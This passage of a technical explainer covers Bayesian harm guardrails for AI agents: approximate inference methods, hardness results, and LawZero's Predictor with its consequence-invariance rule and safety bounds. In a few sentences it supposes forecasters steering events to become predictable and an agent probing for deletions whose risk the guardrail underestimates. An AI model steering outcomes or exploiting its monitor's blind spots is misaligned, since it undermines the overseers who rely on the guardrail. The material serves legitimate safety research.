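*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note from July 2026, argues that the cautious bound by Bengio and colleagues moves the safety problem into its main assumption. To know that the bound holds, the engineers would have to verify that the list of hypotheses includes one that describes the world correctly in every detail that matters for harm. For a system that works in many open-ended situations, the note argues, this amounts to verifying that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is the problem the bound was supposed to solve. The note adds that the guarantee disappears entirely when the assumption fails, rather than weakening gradually.

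The charge of circularity is overstated, because knowing that the right hypothesis is on a list requires much less than knowing which one it is. Engineers might have good grounds for believing that A, B or C is right without knowing which, and the bound would turn that belief into a limit on the probability of harm from each action. They can sometimes ensure realizability easily, too. In the coin example, replacing the two hypotheses with every rate between 0 and 1 includes the true rate, and the version of the bound for continuous sets then applies. This still assumes that the tosses are independent and that the rate never changes.

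Nor does the guarantee have to vanish all at once. Suppose a hypothesis $\tau$ is wrong but close, so that the true process never gives an observation more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the probability that $\tau$ gives it. The argument from Ville's inequality then shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P(\tau\mid D_n)\ge \delta\,P(\tau)\,e^{-n\varepsilon}\quad\text{for all } n.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the floor falls by a factor of 2.7 after 1,000 observations and by a factor of about 22,000 after 10,000. The engineers can allow for this by choosing a smaller $\alpha$ if the record is short. The bound is then safe as long as $\tau$ gives the proposed action a harm probability at least as high as the true one, even if $\tau$ is wrong about other things.

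The criticism still applies to that last condition. Engineers can often discover that their hypotheses predict the record badly. After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, for example, the number of heads will be about 20 standard deviations from what a heads probability of either 0.4 or 0.6 predicts. But a hypothesis that passes every such test on private folders can still be completely wrong about shared ones.

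The note describes the mathematical gap as "tractable in principle" and points to existing work on robust Bayesian inference. Bengio and colleagues suggest another approach, finding bounds that need only partial explanations. People do something similar when they consider what could go wrong before a risky decision, without first building a complete theory of the world. A hypothesis that covered only whether shared folders hold the sole copies of files would be much easier to write down and check than one that also predicted everything else in the log. Bengio and colleagues list finding such bounds as an open problem.

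A longer list of hypotheses is more likely to include the true one, but a very broad list makes the cautious bound block almost every untried action, as it did with the description-length prior.

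## Why exact posteriors are out of reach and how they are approximated

A longer list of hypotheses also takes more computing. Calculating an average harm probability involves two sums, and both grow very quickly. The first is the denominator in Bayes' rule, called the normalising constant, which adds up prior times likelihood over all hypotheses. The second is over all the futures that the action could lead to under each hypothesis.

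The exploding bandit has only 1,024 hypotheses, so a computer can check them all almost instantly. If describing a company's file system took 50 yes-or-no facts, such as whether each team keeps backups, there would be 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) hypotheses. A computer checking a billion per second would need 13 days for one pass, and every new observation changes all the weights. With 100 facts, one pass would take about 40 trillion years.

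The number of futures to sum over grows with the number of steps the check covers. The single deletion at the start had three possible outcomes. An agent that picks one of 50 actions at each of 20 steps has 50²⁰ possible sequences, or about 10³⁴, even if every action has only one outcome.

Some problems allow a shortcut. If the prior treats the 50 facts as independent and each observation concerns only one of them, the posterior splits into 50 separate calculations with two hypotheses each. This doesn't work for the bandit, because each reward depends on the total number of paying features, so what a reward implies about one feature depends on the others. Another shortcut is available if the future depends only on the current state. A program can then work backwards one step at a time, which for 1,000 states takes about a million operations (20 × 1,000 × 50) instead of 10³⁴.

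### Hardness results

A Bayesian belief network describes many uncertain facts by listing, for each one, the other facts that directly affect its probability. Cooper (1990) proved in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* that calculating exact probabilities in these networks is NP-hard. A method that did this quickly for every network would also quickly solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

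A harm check can contain such a puzzle. Suppose 50 facts each hold with probability one half, and a deletion causes harm only if they meet every condition on a long list, where each condition involves three facts. The probability of harm is above zero exactly when some combination of facts meets all the conditions, so anyone who could calculate it would know whether the puzzle has a solution.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating conditional probabilities, such as the probability of harm given the record, is also NP-hard, even if the answer only has to be within 0.49 of the truth. Always answering 0.5 is already within 0.50. Without the record, a program could draw the 50 facts at random 10,000 times and count how often harm follows, which would usually give the harm probability to within 0.01. With the record, the program can use only the draws that agree with it,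 and if only one draw in 10¹⁵ does, there is almost nothing to count. *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference*, from the French research centre CNRS, concludes that the only solution is to simplify the problem.

These theorems apply to methods that have to work on every network. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* points out that some classes of network allow much faster exact calculations, and a particular company's file system might belong to one of them. In practice, the theorems mean that fast approximations have no general guarantee of accuracy. Each of the methods below works well on some problems and can be badly wrong on others, often without warning.

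### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids computing the normalising constant by comparing hypotheses two at a time. In the 50-fact example, the program starts from any hypothesis, changes one randomly chosen fact, and divides the new hypothesis's prior times likelihood by the old one's. The normalising constant would divide both products, so it cancels in this ratio. If the ratio is at least 1, the program moves to the new hypothesis. If the ratio is less than 1, the program moves to the new hypothesis with probability equal to the ratio and otherwise keeps the old one.

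In the long run, the share of steps the program spends at each hypothesis equals that hypothesis's posterior probability. Among the three file hypotheses, a proposed move from A to C succeeds with probability 0.0181/0.8139 ≈ 0.022, and a proposed move back always succeeds. The program spends about 2.2% of its steps at C. The estimate is the average harm probability over all the steps.

For a shared folder, 100 independent draws from the posterior estimate the average of 0.031 with a typical error of 0.013, and 10,000 draws reduce that error to 0.0013. With 100 draws, the errors are lopsided because there is an 11% chance that none is C, and the estimate is then usually close to 0.01.

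When the hypotheses are neural networks, each setting of the network's weights $w$ is a hypothesis, and the program can use the slope of the posterior to choose its steps. The simplest version, Langevin sampling, repeats

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\nabla \ln P(w_t \mid D) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\;\eta_t,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\eta_t$ is random noise from a standard normal distribution. Without the noise, this is ordinary training, which climbs to a nearby peak of the posterior. With it, the weights keep wandering around the peak.

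*Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) divides the error of such sampling methods into three parts. The chain may still be far from the posterior because of where it started, the steps may be too large, or there may be too few samples. An extra accept-or-reject test removes the step-size error, but it requires smaller steps as the number of weights grows. The paper's method leaves out the test and instead trains several networks, then starts a chain of 60,000 steps from each. The method was up to ten times faster than the standard sampler, with predictions at least as good.

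Starting from several networks matters because the posterior of a neural network has many separate modes (peaks). A chain that changes one fact at a time can also get stuck at one mode. If A and C differ in five facts and every hypothesis in between has a millionth of A's weight, the chain will typically try about a million such moves before it leaves A, and then it will usually return to A right away.

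### Importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo

Importance sampling draws hypotheses from a more convenient distribution and corrects for the difference with weights. The best distribution draws each hypothesis in proportion to its true probability times its harm. For the shared folder, that means drawing C 62% of the time, A 31% and B 7%, and every draw then gives exactly 0.031 after weighting. But constructing this distribution requires already knowing the answer. To estimate the probability of rare harmful responses, Angell and colleagues therefore searched a family of altered language models for the closest match, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

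A poor choice of distribution usually makes the action look safer than it is. If the distribution gives C a very low probability, most runs won't sample it, and their estimates of the harm probability will be near 0.01. The few runs that include C will give it a huge weight, and their estimates will be far too high. The method is correct on average over all runs, but that doesn't make a single run reliable for engineers who run it only once.

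Sequential Monte Carlo reduces this problem by adding the data gradually. Suppose the program draws 10,000 hypotheses from the prior, giving about 9,000 copies of A, 800 of B and 200 of C. After each clean private run, it weights each copy by the probability of that run under its hypothesis, then draws a new set of 10,000 in proportion to the weights. After ten runs, the set contains about 9,682 copies of A, 102 of B and 215 of C. When there are many hypotheses, the program also applies a few Markov chain steps after each round so that it doesn't end up with thousands of copies of the same few. If the program started with only 20 copies, there would be a 67% chance that none were of C, and redrawing alone could not add it.

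### Variational inference and the Laplace approximation

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. Engineers choose a family of simple distributions, often one in which the network weights are independent and normally distributed. They then adjust the parameters of a distribution $q$ in that family to minimise its relative entropy to the posterior, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid D))$. The normalising constant only adds a fixed amount to the relative entropy, so the program doesn't need to compute it.

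Leaving out a small part of the posterior adds very little relative entropy, even when that part accounts for most of the harm probability. Suppose the family can cover only one of the three file hypotheses. The best choice puts all the weight on A, which gives a relative entropy of −ln 0.968, or about 0.03 nats. By this measure the fit is excellent, but the harm probability for a shared folder drops from 0.031 to 0.01. Leaving out a hypothesis with a weight of one in a million adds only about a millionth of a nat. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) notes that variational fits often collapse onto a single mode.

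The Laplace approximation is simpler still. It finds the most probable parameter values and centers a normal distribution on them, with a width that matches the curvature of the log posterior there. After ten harmless runs with a uniform prior on a single harm rate, the exact posterior has an average of 0.083 and a 95% quantile of 0.24. Applying the approximation to the log-odds of harm gives about 0.12 and 0.34. If it is applied to the rate itself, the most probable rate is zero, so the fitted distribution puts half its probability on negative harm rates.

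In large networks, the full curvature matrix is too large to use. It has one row and one column per weight, so a million weights need a trillion entries. A common compromise is to include only the last layer's weights. For language models, researchers often apply the method to an adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a model whose other weights stay fixed. Even then the full matrix is too large, and *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the first version of this method needed two further approximations. The result also leaves out uncertainty about the fixed weights, which hold most of what the model has learned.

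### Ensembles of networks

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately from different random starting points, with their predictions weighted equally. It can cover several modes of the posterior, which the Laplace approximation cannot. But the share of networks that end up at a mode depends on training, and may not match that mode's share of the posterior probability.

Suppose each of ten networks has a 2.2% chance of learning hypothesis C and otherwise learns A. There is an 80% chance that none learns C, in which case the ensemble gives a harm probability of 0.01 for a shared folder. If exactly one does, the ensemble gives 0.099. No ensemble of ten could produce the exact average of 0.031, which lies between these two values.

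The methods can be combined by fitting a local distribution around each network in an ensemble. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, tested this on image, text and chemistry tasks, with up to 20 networks per ensemble. Among the larger ensembles, the plain ones generally made better predictions than those with local distributions on data similar to the training data. The ensembles with local distributions did slightly better on unfamiliar data, but often with worse predictions on familiar data. That trade-off may be necessary for a guardrail, since the shared folder is the unfamiliar case.

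### Comparisons with reference posteriors

To measure an approximation's error, researchers compare it with a posterior they trust, such as the exact formula that exists for some simple models. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (2026) used 18 problems with exact formulas to test a network trained to output posteriors directly. Adding importance sampling reduced the error in the posterior mean from 0.047 to 0.012 and the relative error in the covariance from 7.3% to 4.5%. Intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so 92% of the time without importance sampling and 89% with it.

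A neural network's posterior has no exact formula, so the usual reference is a very long run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a Markov chain method that uses the posterior's slope to take long steps. According to Jordahn and colleagues, some chains in the largest such run, from 2021, needed more than 60 million passes through a standard set of small images. Later researchers questioned whether even these chains had fully explored the posterior. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that approximations requiring less computation often differ substantially from this reference.

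Results on small networks conflict. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) found that, for networks with about 700 weights, sampling gave better predictions and uncertainty estimates than the Laplace approximation, variational inference or an ensemble of ten, with only 25% more computation than the ensemble. But in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), variational inference generally gave better uncertainty estimates than Markov chain Monte Carlo. A fit that misses modes would underestimate the uncertainty, but *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2025) found that variational inference overestimated it on a network with two neurons. Because the error can go in either direction, engineers can't fix a fast approximation just by widening its distribution.

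*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) tested larger networks, but only on whether samplers correctly describe the region around one trained solution. It used networks without the usual non-linear steps, because theory then gives an exact value for how quickly the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the standard for "nearly optimal" tightens. On networks with up to about 100 million weights, all five samplers could get this value right on average at some step size, but a significant fraction of the plain Langevin runs broke down at those step sizes. On a small language model, plain Langevin sampling could also return plausible but inaccurate values with no obvious warning. A variant that scales the steps separately for each weight was more reliable, and its failures were easier to notice.

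Hitchcock and Hoogland also show that existing proofs of convergence to the whole posterior rely on assumptions that fail for these networks. And 100 million weights is small compared with the about 8 billion in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Angell and colleagues tested.

### Rare hypotheses

Most of these comparisons measure typical predictions or central intervals, so an approximation can do well on them and still miss a rare, dangerous hypothesis. Suppose a hypothesis has a posterior weight of one in a million. To draw it at least once with 95% probability, a sampler needs

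$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-10^{-6})} \approx 3 \text{ million}$$

independent draws, which is the rule of three again. Successive steps of a Markov chain are similar to one another, and Sommer and colleagues report that standard samplers get about one effective draw from every ten, so the realistic number is closer to 30 million. A method that settles on one mode may never find the hypothesis, however long it runs.

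Missed hypotheses can distort a guardrail's cautious bound far more than its average harm probability. If a sampler misses hypotheses with total weight $m$, the average is wrong by at most $m$, so missing a hypothesis with a weight of one in a million barely changes it. The cautious bound can be wrong by almost 1, because a single hypothesis can determine it. With the $\alpha$ of about 4 × 10⁻³² that a 100-bit description required, a sampler would need nearly 10³² draws to be reasonably sure of seeing one hypothesis at the edge of the plausible set.

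### Searching for the plausible set

Sampling the posterior is therefore a poor way to find the plausible set. Listing the set's hypotheses from most to least probable is no easier in general, because finding even the most probable one is NP-hard in Bayesian networks. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* proves that this stays true for several restricted kinds of network.

Testing a hypothesis is much easier than finding one. The program multiplies the hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and compares the product with $\alpha$ times the sum of these products for that hypothesis and all the more probable ones found so far. An incomplete search can only make this sum too small, so the program never wrongly drops a hypothesis it has found. It may keep some that don't belong and block an action needlessly. It will set the bound too low only if the search missed the hypothesis that predicts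 the most harm.

This suggests searching for dangerous hypotheses directly. Suppose the hypothesis with a weight of one in a million makes harm certain, while all the others give it a probability of 0.01. A sampler that draws hypotheses in proportion to posterior times harm probability will pick the dangerous one about once in 10,000 draws, so it needs about 30,000 draws instead of 3 million. If it uses the square of the harm probability, it needs only about 300. This distorts how often each hypothesis is drawn, but that doesn't matter here because the program tests each one by its actual prior and likelihood. A Markov chain still has to be able to reach the dangerous hypothesis from the others.

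Bengio and colleagues suggest a related technique called annealing, which lowers a "temperature" $T$ as the search goes on. Applied to the i.i.d. rule, it samples hypotheses in proportion to

$$\big[P(\tau \mid D)\,h(\tau)\big]^{1/T}.$$

For the shared folder, the search picks C 62% of the time at $T=1$ and 94% of the time at $T=0.25$. As $T$ approaches zero, it settles on the hypothesis with the largest product. If the temperature falls too quickly, the search can get stuck at a hypothesis that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Bengio and colleagues list efficient search as an open problem because the guardrail has to search while the agent waits.

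For continuous hypotheses, the set that compares each posterior density with its prior makes part of the task easier. A hypothesis belongs to it when $P(D\mid\tau)\ge\delta\,P(D)$, where $P(D)$ is the normalising constant, so no ranking is necessary. As with the set that Kirschner and colleagues use, a lower limit on $P(D)$ keeps the guarantee, and variational inference provides one:

$$\ln P(D) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\big[\ln P(D\mid\tau)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,P).$$

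This holds for any $q$, even one that fits very poorly. In the file example, a $q$ that puts all its weight on A gives a lower limit of 0.814, compared with the exact value of 0.841. So although this $q$ misses C when used to estimate the average, it works well for deciding which hypotheses to keep. Finding the most dangerous hypothesis in the set remains difficult.

### Searching for dangerous futures

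The sum over futures allows a similar search. Suppose that, under one hypothesis, a deletion does lasting damage only if the backup has failed, the deletion spreads to every synchronised copy, the recovery bin is empty and nobody notices for a month. If each condition has a probability of 0.1 given the earlier ones, the probability of harm is 0.0001, and 4,000 direct simulations will probably include no harmful outcomes.

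Splitting the event into steps, as Eshra and colleagues did for excessively long responses, works much better. The program simulates 1,000 futures, keeps the 100 or so in which the backup has failed, copies them until there are 1,000 again, and continues to the next step. With 4,000 simulations in total, the typical error is about 19% in the ideal case. Direct simulation would need about 280,000 to reach the same error. But the method requires knowing which intermediate events lead towards harm, and the estimate will leave out the risk of losing files by any route missing from the simulation.

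Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply splitting to the internal activations of small language models to estimate how often a random input makes the model choose a particular word, for words with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Earlier methods based on importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest words, and so gave an estimate of zero. Another earlier method recombines parts of the activations as if they were independent, which avoids zeros but tends to overestimate. Splitting was less biased than this method. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting also did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model.

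The ranking could reverse when underestimates are penalized more heavily than overestimates. One standard score for such estimates, the Itakura–Saito loss, is $\ln(p/q)+q/p-1$ for an estimate $p$ of a true probability $q$. The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. Under this score, the method that tends to overestimate could beat splitting, and Parulekar and Liu suggest that people checking for catastrophic risks may prefer that method for this reason.

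## Training a neural network to report the posterior

Sampling and search start over whenever the agent proposes a new action or the record grows, and the agent has to wait while they run. Amortised inference does most of this computation in advance. Engineers train a neural network on many different records and questions, and the trained network then computes an answer to each new question in one quick pass.

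The simplest version needs only a simulator. Take the 100,000 imaginary companies from earlier. A training program shows the network one company's record and a proposed deletion, and the network outputs a probability of harm $q$. The program then simulates the deletion and charges a penalty of $-\ln q$ if harm occurs and $-\ln(1-q)$ if it doesn't. Among the companies with ten clean private runs, 3.1% of shared deletions do harm, so the average penalty for a question about one is

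$$-0.031\ln q - 0.969\ln(1-q).$$

The expected loss is smallest at $q = 0.031$, the average harm probability. The network can therefore learn to report this probability without calculating the weight of any hypothesis.

But an error on any single question has little effect on the training loss. If the network outputs 0.01 here, its average loss on this question rises by only 0.014 nats. If one training question in 1,000 concerns shared folders, the error adds about 0.000014 nats to the overall average, which the noise of training can easily hide. With a threshold of 0.02, the same error makes the guardrail allow deletions that it should block.

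### Generative flow networks

Almost no simulated record will resemble a long, detailed real one. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, can train on the real record instead. It builds a hypothesis one decision at a time, and training adjusts the probabilities of those decisions until the network generates each hypothesis with its posterior probability.

Write $s_0$ for the empty starting point, $s_1, s_2, \dots$ for the partly built hypotheses and $s_m=\tau$ for the finished one. The network gives a probability $P_F(s_{i+1}\mid s_i)$ to each possible next step, and a backward probability $P_B(s_i\mid s_{i+1})$ to each way of undoing a step. The reward for finishing at $\tau$ is its prior times its likelihood. The trajectory-balance condition, which Nikolay Malkin and colleagues proposed in 2022, requires every route to satisfy

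$$Z\prod_{i=0}^{m-1}P_F(s_{i+1}\mid s_i)=P(\tau)\,P(D\mid\tau)\prod_{i=0}^{m-1}P_B(s_i\mid s_{i+1}),$$

where $Z$ is a single number that the network also learns.

To see why this produces posterior samples, add up both sides over all the routes that end at $\tau$. The left side becomes $Z$ times the probability that the network finishes at $\tau$. On the right, the backward probabilities add up to 1, because undoing steps from $\tau$ always leads back to the start by some route. So

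$$Z\times P(\text{finish at }\tau)=P(\tau)\,P(D\mid\tau).$$

Adding this up over all hypotheses shows that $Z$ is the normalising constant in Bayes' rule, and dividing by it gives the posterior.

In the file example, the network might first choose whether the risk depends on the type of folder. If it does, the hypothesis is C. Otherwise, the network chooses between a low rate, which gives A, and a high rate, which gives B. Only one route leads to each hypothesis, so the backward probabilities are all 1. The condition holds when $Z = 0.8406$ and the network chooses "depends" with probability 0.0215 and, if it doesn't, the low rate with probability 0.9896. The network then reaches A with probability 0.9785 × 0.9896 ≈ 0.968, which is A's posterior weight.

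A program can usually build a larger hypothesis by several routes. For example, it can draw the three arrows of a causal diagram in six orders. If the backward rule removes arrows uniformly at random, each order has a backward probability of 1/6 and accounts for a sixth of the diagram's posterior weight.

Training reduces the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. An untrained network that chooses between the two options at each decision with equal probability and starts with $Z=1$ has a squared error of 11.0 on the route to C and 1.4 on the route to A. Training then makes C less likely and A more likely. Each correction needs only one route, not a sum over all hypotheses.

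Engineers can take the routes from any source, and they have good reason to include routes that lead to dangerous hypotheses. If training never tries the route to C, the network can reach zero training error on the other two routes with $Z=0.8225$. It would then put the harm probability of a shared deletion at 0.012 instead of the correct 0.031.

The early demonstrations were narrow. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced GFlowNets in 2021 to propose varied molecules. Tristan Deleu and colleagues used them in 2022 to sample causal graphs, and in 2024 Edward Hu and colleagues trained language models to sample hidden chains of reasoning. Amortised inference has since done well on problems with exact answers, such as the 18 problems in the 2026 work on amortized factor inference networks, but open-ended questions about the world have no exact answers to check the results against.

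### A posterior over statements

LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, wants to train a network to estimate the posterior probability of almost any statement people can put into words. Bengio and colleagues give the fullest technical account of this plan in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the 2026 paper whose log-odds guardrail appeared earlier. The network, called the Predictor, takes a statement $y$ and some context $x$ and returns a probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05.

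The target is the posterior

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n),$$

where $P_0$ is the prior and $D_n$ is a fixed dataset of $n$ observations. The hypotheses are causal models, written as programs that work out whether each statement is true from other statements and random noise. The prior might favour shorter programs. The paper assumes realizability, and defends it by pointing out that a program can express every known scientific model.

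### Separating claims from facts

A network trained to continue ordinary text learns to repeat common mistakes and to imitate the aims of the people who wrote the text. To address this, LawZero rewrites the training data before the Predictor is trained on it, a step called contextualization. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and mathematical proofs become factual statements. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a particular source made a claim at a particular time. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) note in *The Scientist AI* that even when a claim is false, it is true that somebody made it. For example, it is true that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, although he was wrong.

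Whether a claim is true then becomes a latent variable, an unobserved quantity the Predictor has to estimate. Suppose an administrator writes that a shared folder has a backup. Half of these folders have one, and administrators claim a backup for 95% of the folders that have one and 40% of those that don't, perhaps because they trust a nightly job that sometimes fails. The message raises the probability of a backup from 0.5 to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.40) ≈ 0.70, whereas a system that took the message as fact would raise it to 1.

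If ten colleagues forward the message, the probability should stay at 0.70. A system that treated the 11 copies as independent would reach odds of more than 13,000 to 1. Fornasiere and colleagues make the same point about an internet full of claims that the Earth is flat. After contextualization, the claims provide information about the people who make them and need not affect the Predictor's belief about the Earth.

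The sorting program can make mistakes, and some records, such as a log entry that no files were lost, could belong in either category. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare and recommend checking the data and abstaining more often where errors matter.

It is harder to ensure that factual statements keep their intended meaning. Outside science, most of the data are communication acts, so the Predictor might learn to interpret "the folder has a backup" to mean "a competent administrator would say it has a backup". Both readings can fit the messages, much as "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" both fit the log.

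Bengio and colleagues reply that the literal reading explains more. One fact about the backup accounts for the messages, the restore times, the disk usage and the disagreements between people, so it should be the more compact explanation. They say this premise needs testing. It looks weakest where everyone shares the same mistake, because people's beliefs then predict what they write better than the truth does.

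### Training without regard to consequences

The paper requires a training objective $J$ that is zero at the posterior and positive everywhere else:

$$J(P_n)=0,\qquad J(Q)>0\ \text{ for every } Q\neq P_n.$$

The paper does not specify the formula. Trajectory balance is a natural candidate because a network with zero error on every route samples exactly from the posterior. The paper cites the 2022 work on causal graphs as an early implementation.

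An accurate forecaster can still have a bad incentive if its forecasts affect events. LawZero gives the example of a World Cup player who predicts that his own team will lose and then throws the game. The usual penalties create this incentive because they are lower on average for predictable events. Even a perfect forecast receives an average penalty of 0.69 nats for an event with probability 0.5, compared with 0.056 nats for an event with probability 0.01. If training used the events that followed each released forecast, it could favour networks that make the world more predictable.

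LawZero therefore requires "consequence invariance", which forbids any training signal that depends on the effects of releasing the Predictor's answers. The dataset stays fixed during a training run, and developers may not choose between versions of the Predictor by comparing what happened after deployment. They can add observations made after deployment to the dataset for a later run.

The Predictor must still forecast the effects of its own answers, which it does by treating a released answer as an intervention, in the sense of Pearl's $do$. Suppose a team is told that it will lose its files with probability $q$ and responds by making extra copies, so that the real probability becomes $0.4-0.3q$. The forecast stays correct after release only if $q = 0.4-0.3q$, which gives $q = 0.4/1.3 \approx 0.31$. Some self-fulfilling forecasts have several such solutions, and separate software then has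 to choose one by explicit rules. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the one that commits to the least about the future. They also say that accurately answering what-if questions about releasing a forecast is still an open problem.

Training is consequence-invariant if it treats two Predictors alike whenever they differ only by a relabelling of the future that leaves the past and the prior unchanged. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor's forecasts influence the direction. An invariant Predictor that pushes the number towards +5 from one side must push it equally hard towards −5 from the other, so it can't steer to +5 from everywhere. It can still steer to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries the world has, and the authors say it is hard to certify from a system's outward behaviour.

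A business could also find the rule difficult to follow. If it replaces its guardrail after customers complain, it is choosing between Predictors by their consequences, even if the complaints are never used in training.

### The Explainer

A second network, the Explainer, helps with questions that are too hard for a single pass. It proposes latent statements that might matter, and the Predictor estimates how likely they are to be true. For a deletion from a shared folder, it might propose that teams keep their only copies in shared folders. In the file example, the Predictor should give this statement a probability of 0.0215, and harm a probability of 0.90 if the statement is true and 0.012 if it is false. The weighted average is again 0.031. In practice, the system samples the truth values and averages the answers over several sets of statements.

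When a question involves someone's claim, the Explainer must include a statement about whether the claim is true. Training then also adjusts the Predictor's estimates of things that nobody observed directly.

Fornasiere and colleagues, who call the Explainer a generator and the Predictor an estimator, argue that only the estimator has to be neutral, because it evaluates everything the generator produces. They compare this to a limited but trustworthy verifier checking the proofs of a powerful, untrusted prover. The arrangement protects better against false statements than against omissions. If the Explainer's output never includes the possibility that a folder holds the only copies, the Predictor must account for that possibility unaided.

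### Confident errors

Bengio and colleagues pay special attention to answers that are much more confident than the exact posterior. They call a Predictor epistemically cautious if such answers become vanishingly rare with more training. For a level $\rho$, a dangerous failure is an answer with

$$Q(y\mid x)<\frac{\rho}{2}\quad\text{while}\quad P_n(y\mid x)>\rho,$$

and the definition treats confidence near 1 in the same way. With $\rho=0.02$, an output of 0.009 for the shared folder is a failure because the exact value is 0.031. An output of 0.012 is not, although it would also pass a guardrail with a threshold of 0.02. The full definition covers every $\rho$, so with enough training this smaller error must become rare too.

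The proof takes one step. Every failure is an error of more than $\rho/2$, and the paper assumes that the share of questions with errors above any fixed size shrinks to zero. The result depends almost entirely on this assumption, which concerns the usual mix of questions. An agent that searches for deletions whose risk the Predictor underestimates would produce a different one.

### The guardrail and its limits

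The Predictor also supplies the harm estimates for the log-odds guardrail described earlier. The paper calls the guardrail's threshold $\alpha$. This $\alpha$ limits added risk, whereas the $\alpha$ of the plausible set was a share of posterior weight. At $\alpha=0.7$, the guardrail allows an answer to roughly double the odds of harm.

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of success and estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the system returns no prediction. The rule measures only the risk that the answer adds. Release would raise the log-odds of harm by 3.7 if the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, but by only 0.05 if it were already 29%, in which case a guardrail with $\alpha=0.7$ would let the answer through.

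Log-odds are sensitive to changes in the probability of rare disasters. If an answer raises a disaster's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, the log-odds increase by 6.9. But the overall measure of risk avoids infinite values by raising every probability below a small floor to that floor. With a floor of one in a million, the same increase would count as zero.

Small increases can also accumulate. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds by 0.05 and the increases added up, the odds of harm would rise by a factor of 148. The paper therefore sets a second limit, $A_{\text{safe}}$, on the whole deployment. A Predictor's total added risk is

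$$a_H(Q)=\Big[\operatorname{logit}P_n\big(H\mid do(\text{guarded answers})\big)-\operatorname{logit}P_n\big(H\mid do(\text{no answers})\big)\Big]_+,$$

where "logit" stands for the log-odds and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. The Predictor counts as dangerous if $a_H(Q)>A_{\text{safe}}$. Keeping each answer below $\alpha$ does not ensure that the total stays below $A_{\text{safe}}$, even for the exact posterior, so engineers have to check or assume this separately.

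### The bound on dangerous Predictors

The central theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Training starts from random weights, so at every stage there is a range of Predictors that it might have produced. Bengio and colleagues sort all of these into narrow bands by their training error $J$. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times training can multiply that share within a band. At every training step,

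$$P(\text{the Predictor is dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

This holds because the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is a weighted average of the share of Predictors in each band that are dangerous after training, where the weights are the probabilities of landing in each band. Each share is at most $C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}$, so the average is too. For instance, if one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band and training multiplies no band's share by more than 1,000, the final probability is at most one in a million.

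The bands are necessary because almost all random networks are useless, so a low share of dangerous ones among them would be little evidence about accurate networks. But drawing random weights practically never produces an accurate network, so nobody can measure $R_{\text{shell}}$ for accurate networks. The paper acknowledges that neither number is directly computable in practice, and it describes the theorem as algebraic once the limit $C_{\text{bad}}$ is granted. The safety case therefore depends on the paper's reasons for expecting both numbers to be small.

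### Are dangerous Predictors rare?

Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot slowly harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each, which requires its guardrail to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If 1% of Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be $0.01^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}$. They say that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

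The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent, as it was for the hundred shared deletions. One mistaken belief, such as that slow emotional influence is harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors. If one Predictor in 10,000 held this belief, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be at least 0.0001. The bound is higher still for an event that needs only one error, such as deleting the only copy of a payroll database. With the same 1% error rate, it could not fall below 0.01. The paper therefore restricts its argument to harms that are unlikely to follow from a single mistake, unless the mistake is very large.

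An appendix replaces the independence calculation with a geometric one. Within a band $B$, the probability that a Predictor is dangerous at step $t$ is at most

$$\exp\!\big[K_B(t)+K_B^{\mu}+\ln N_H(B)-d_B\Psi_B\big].$$

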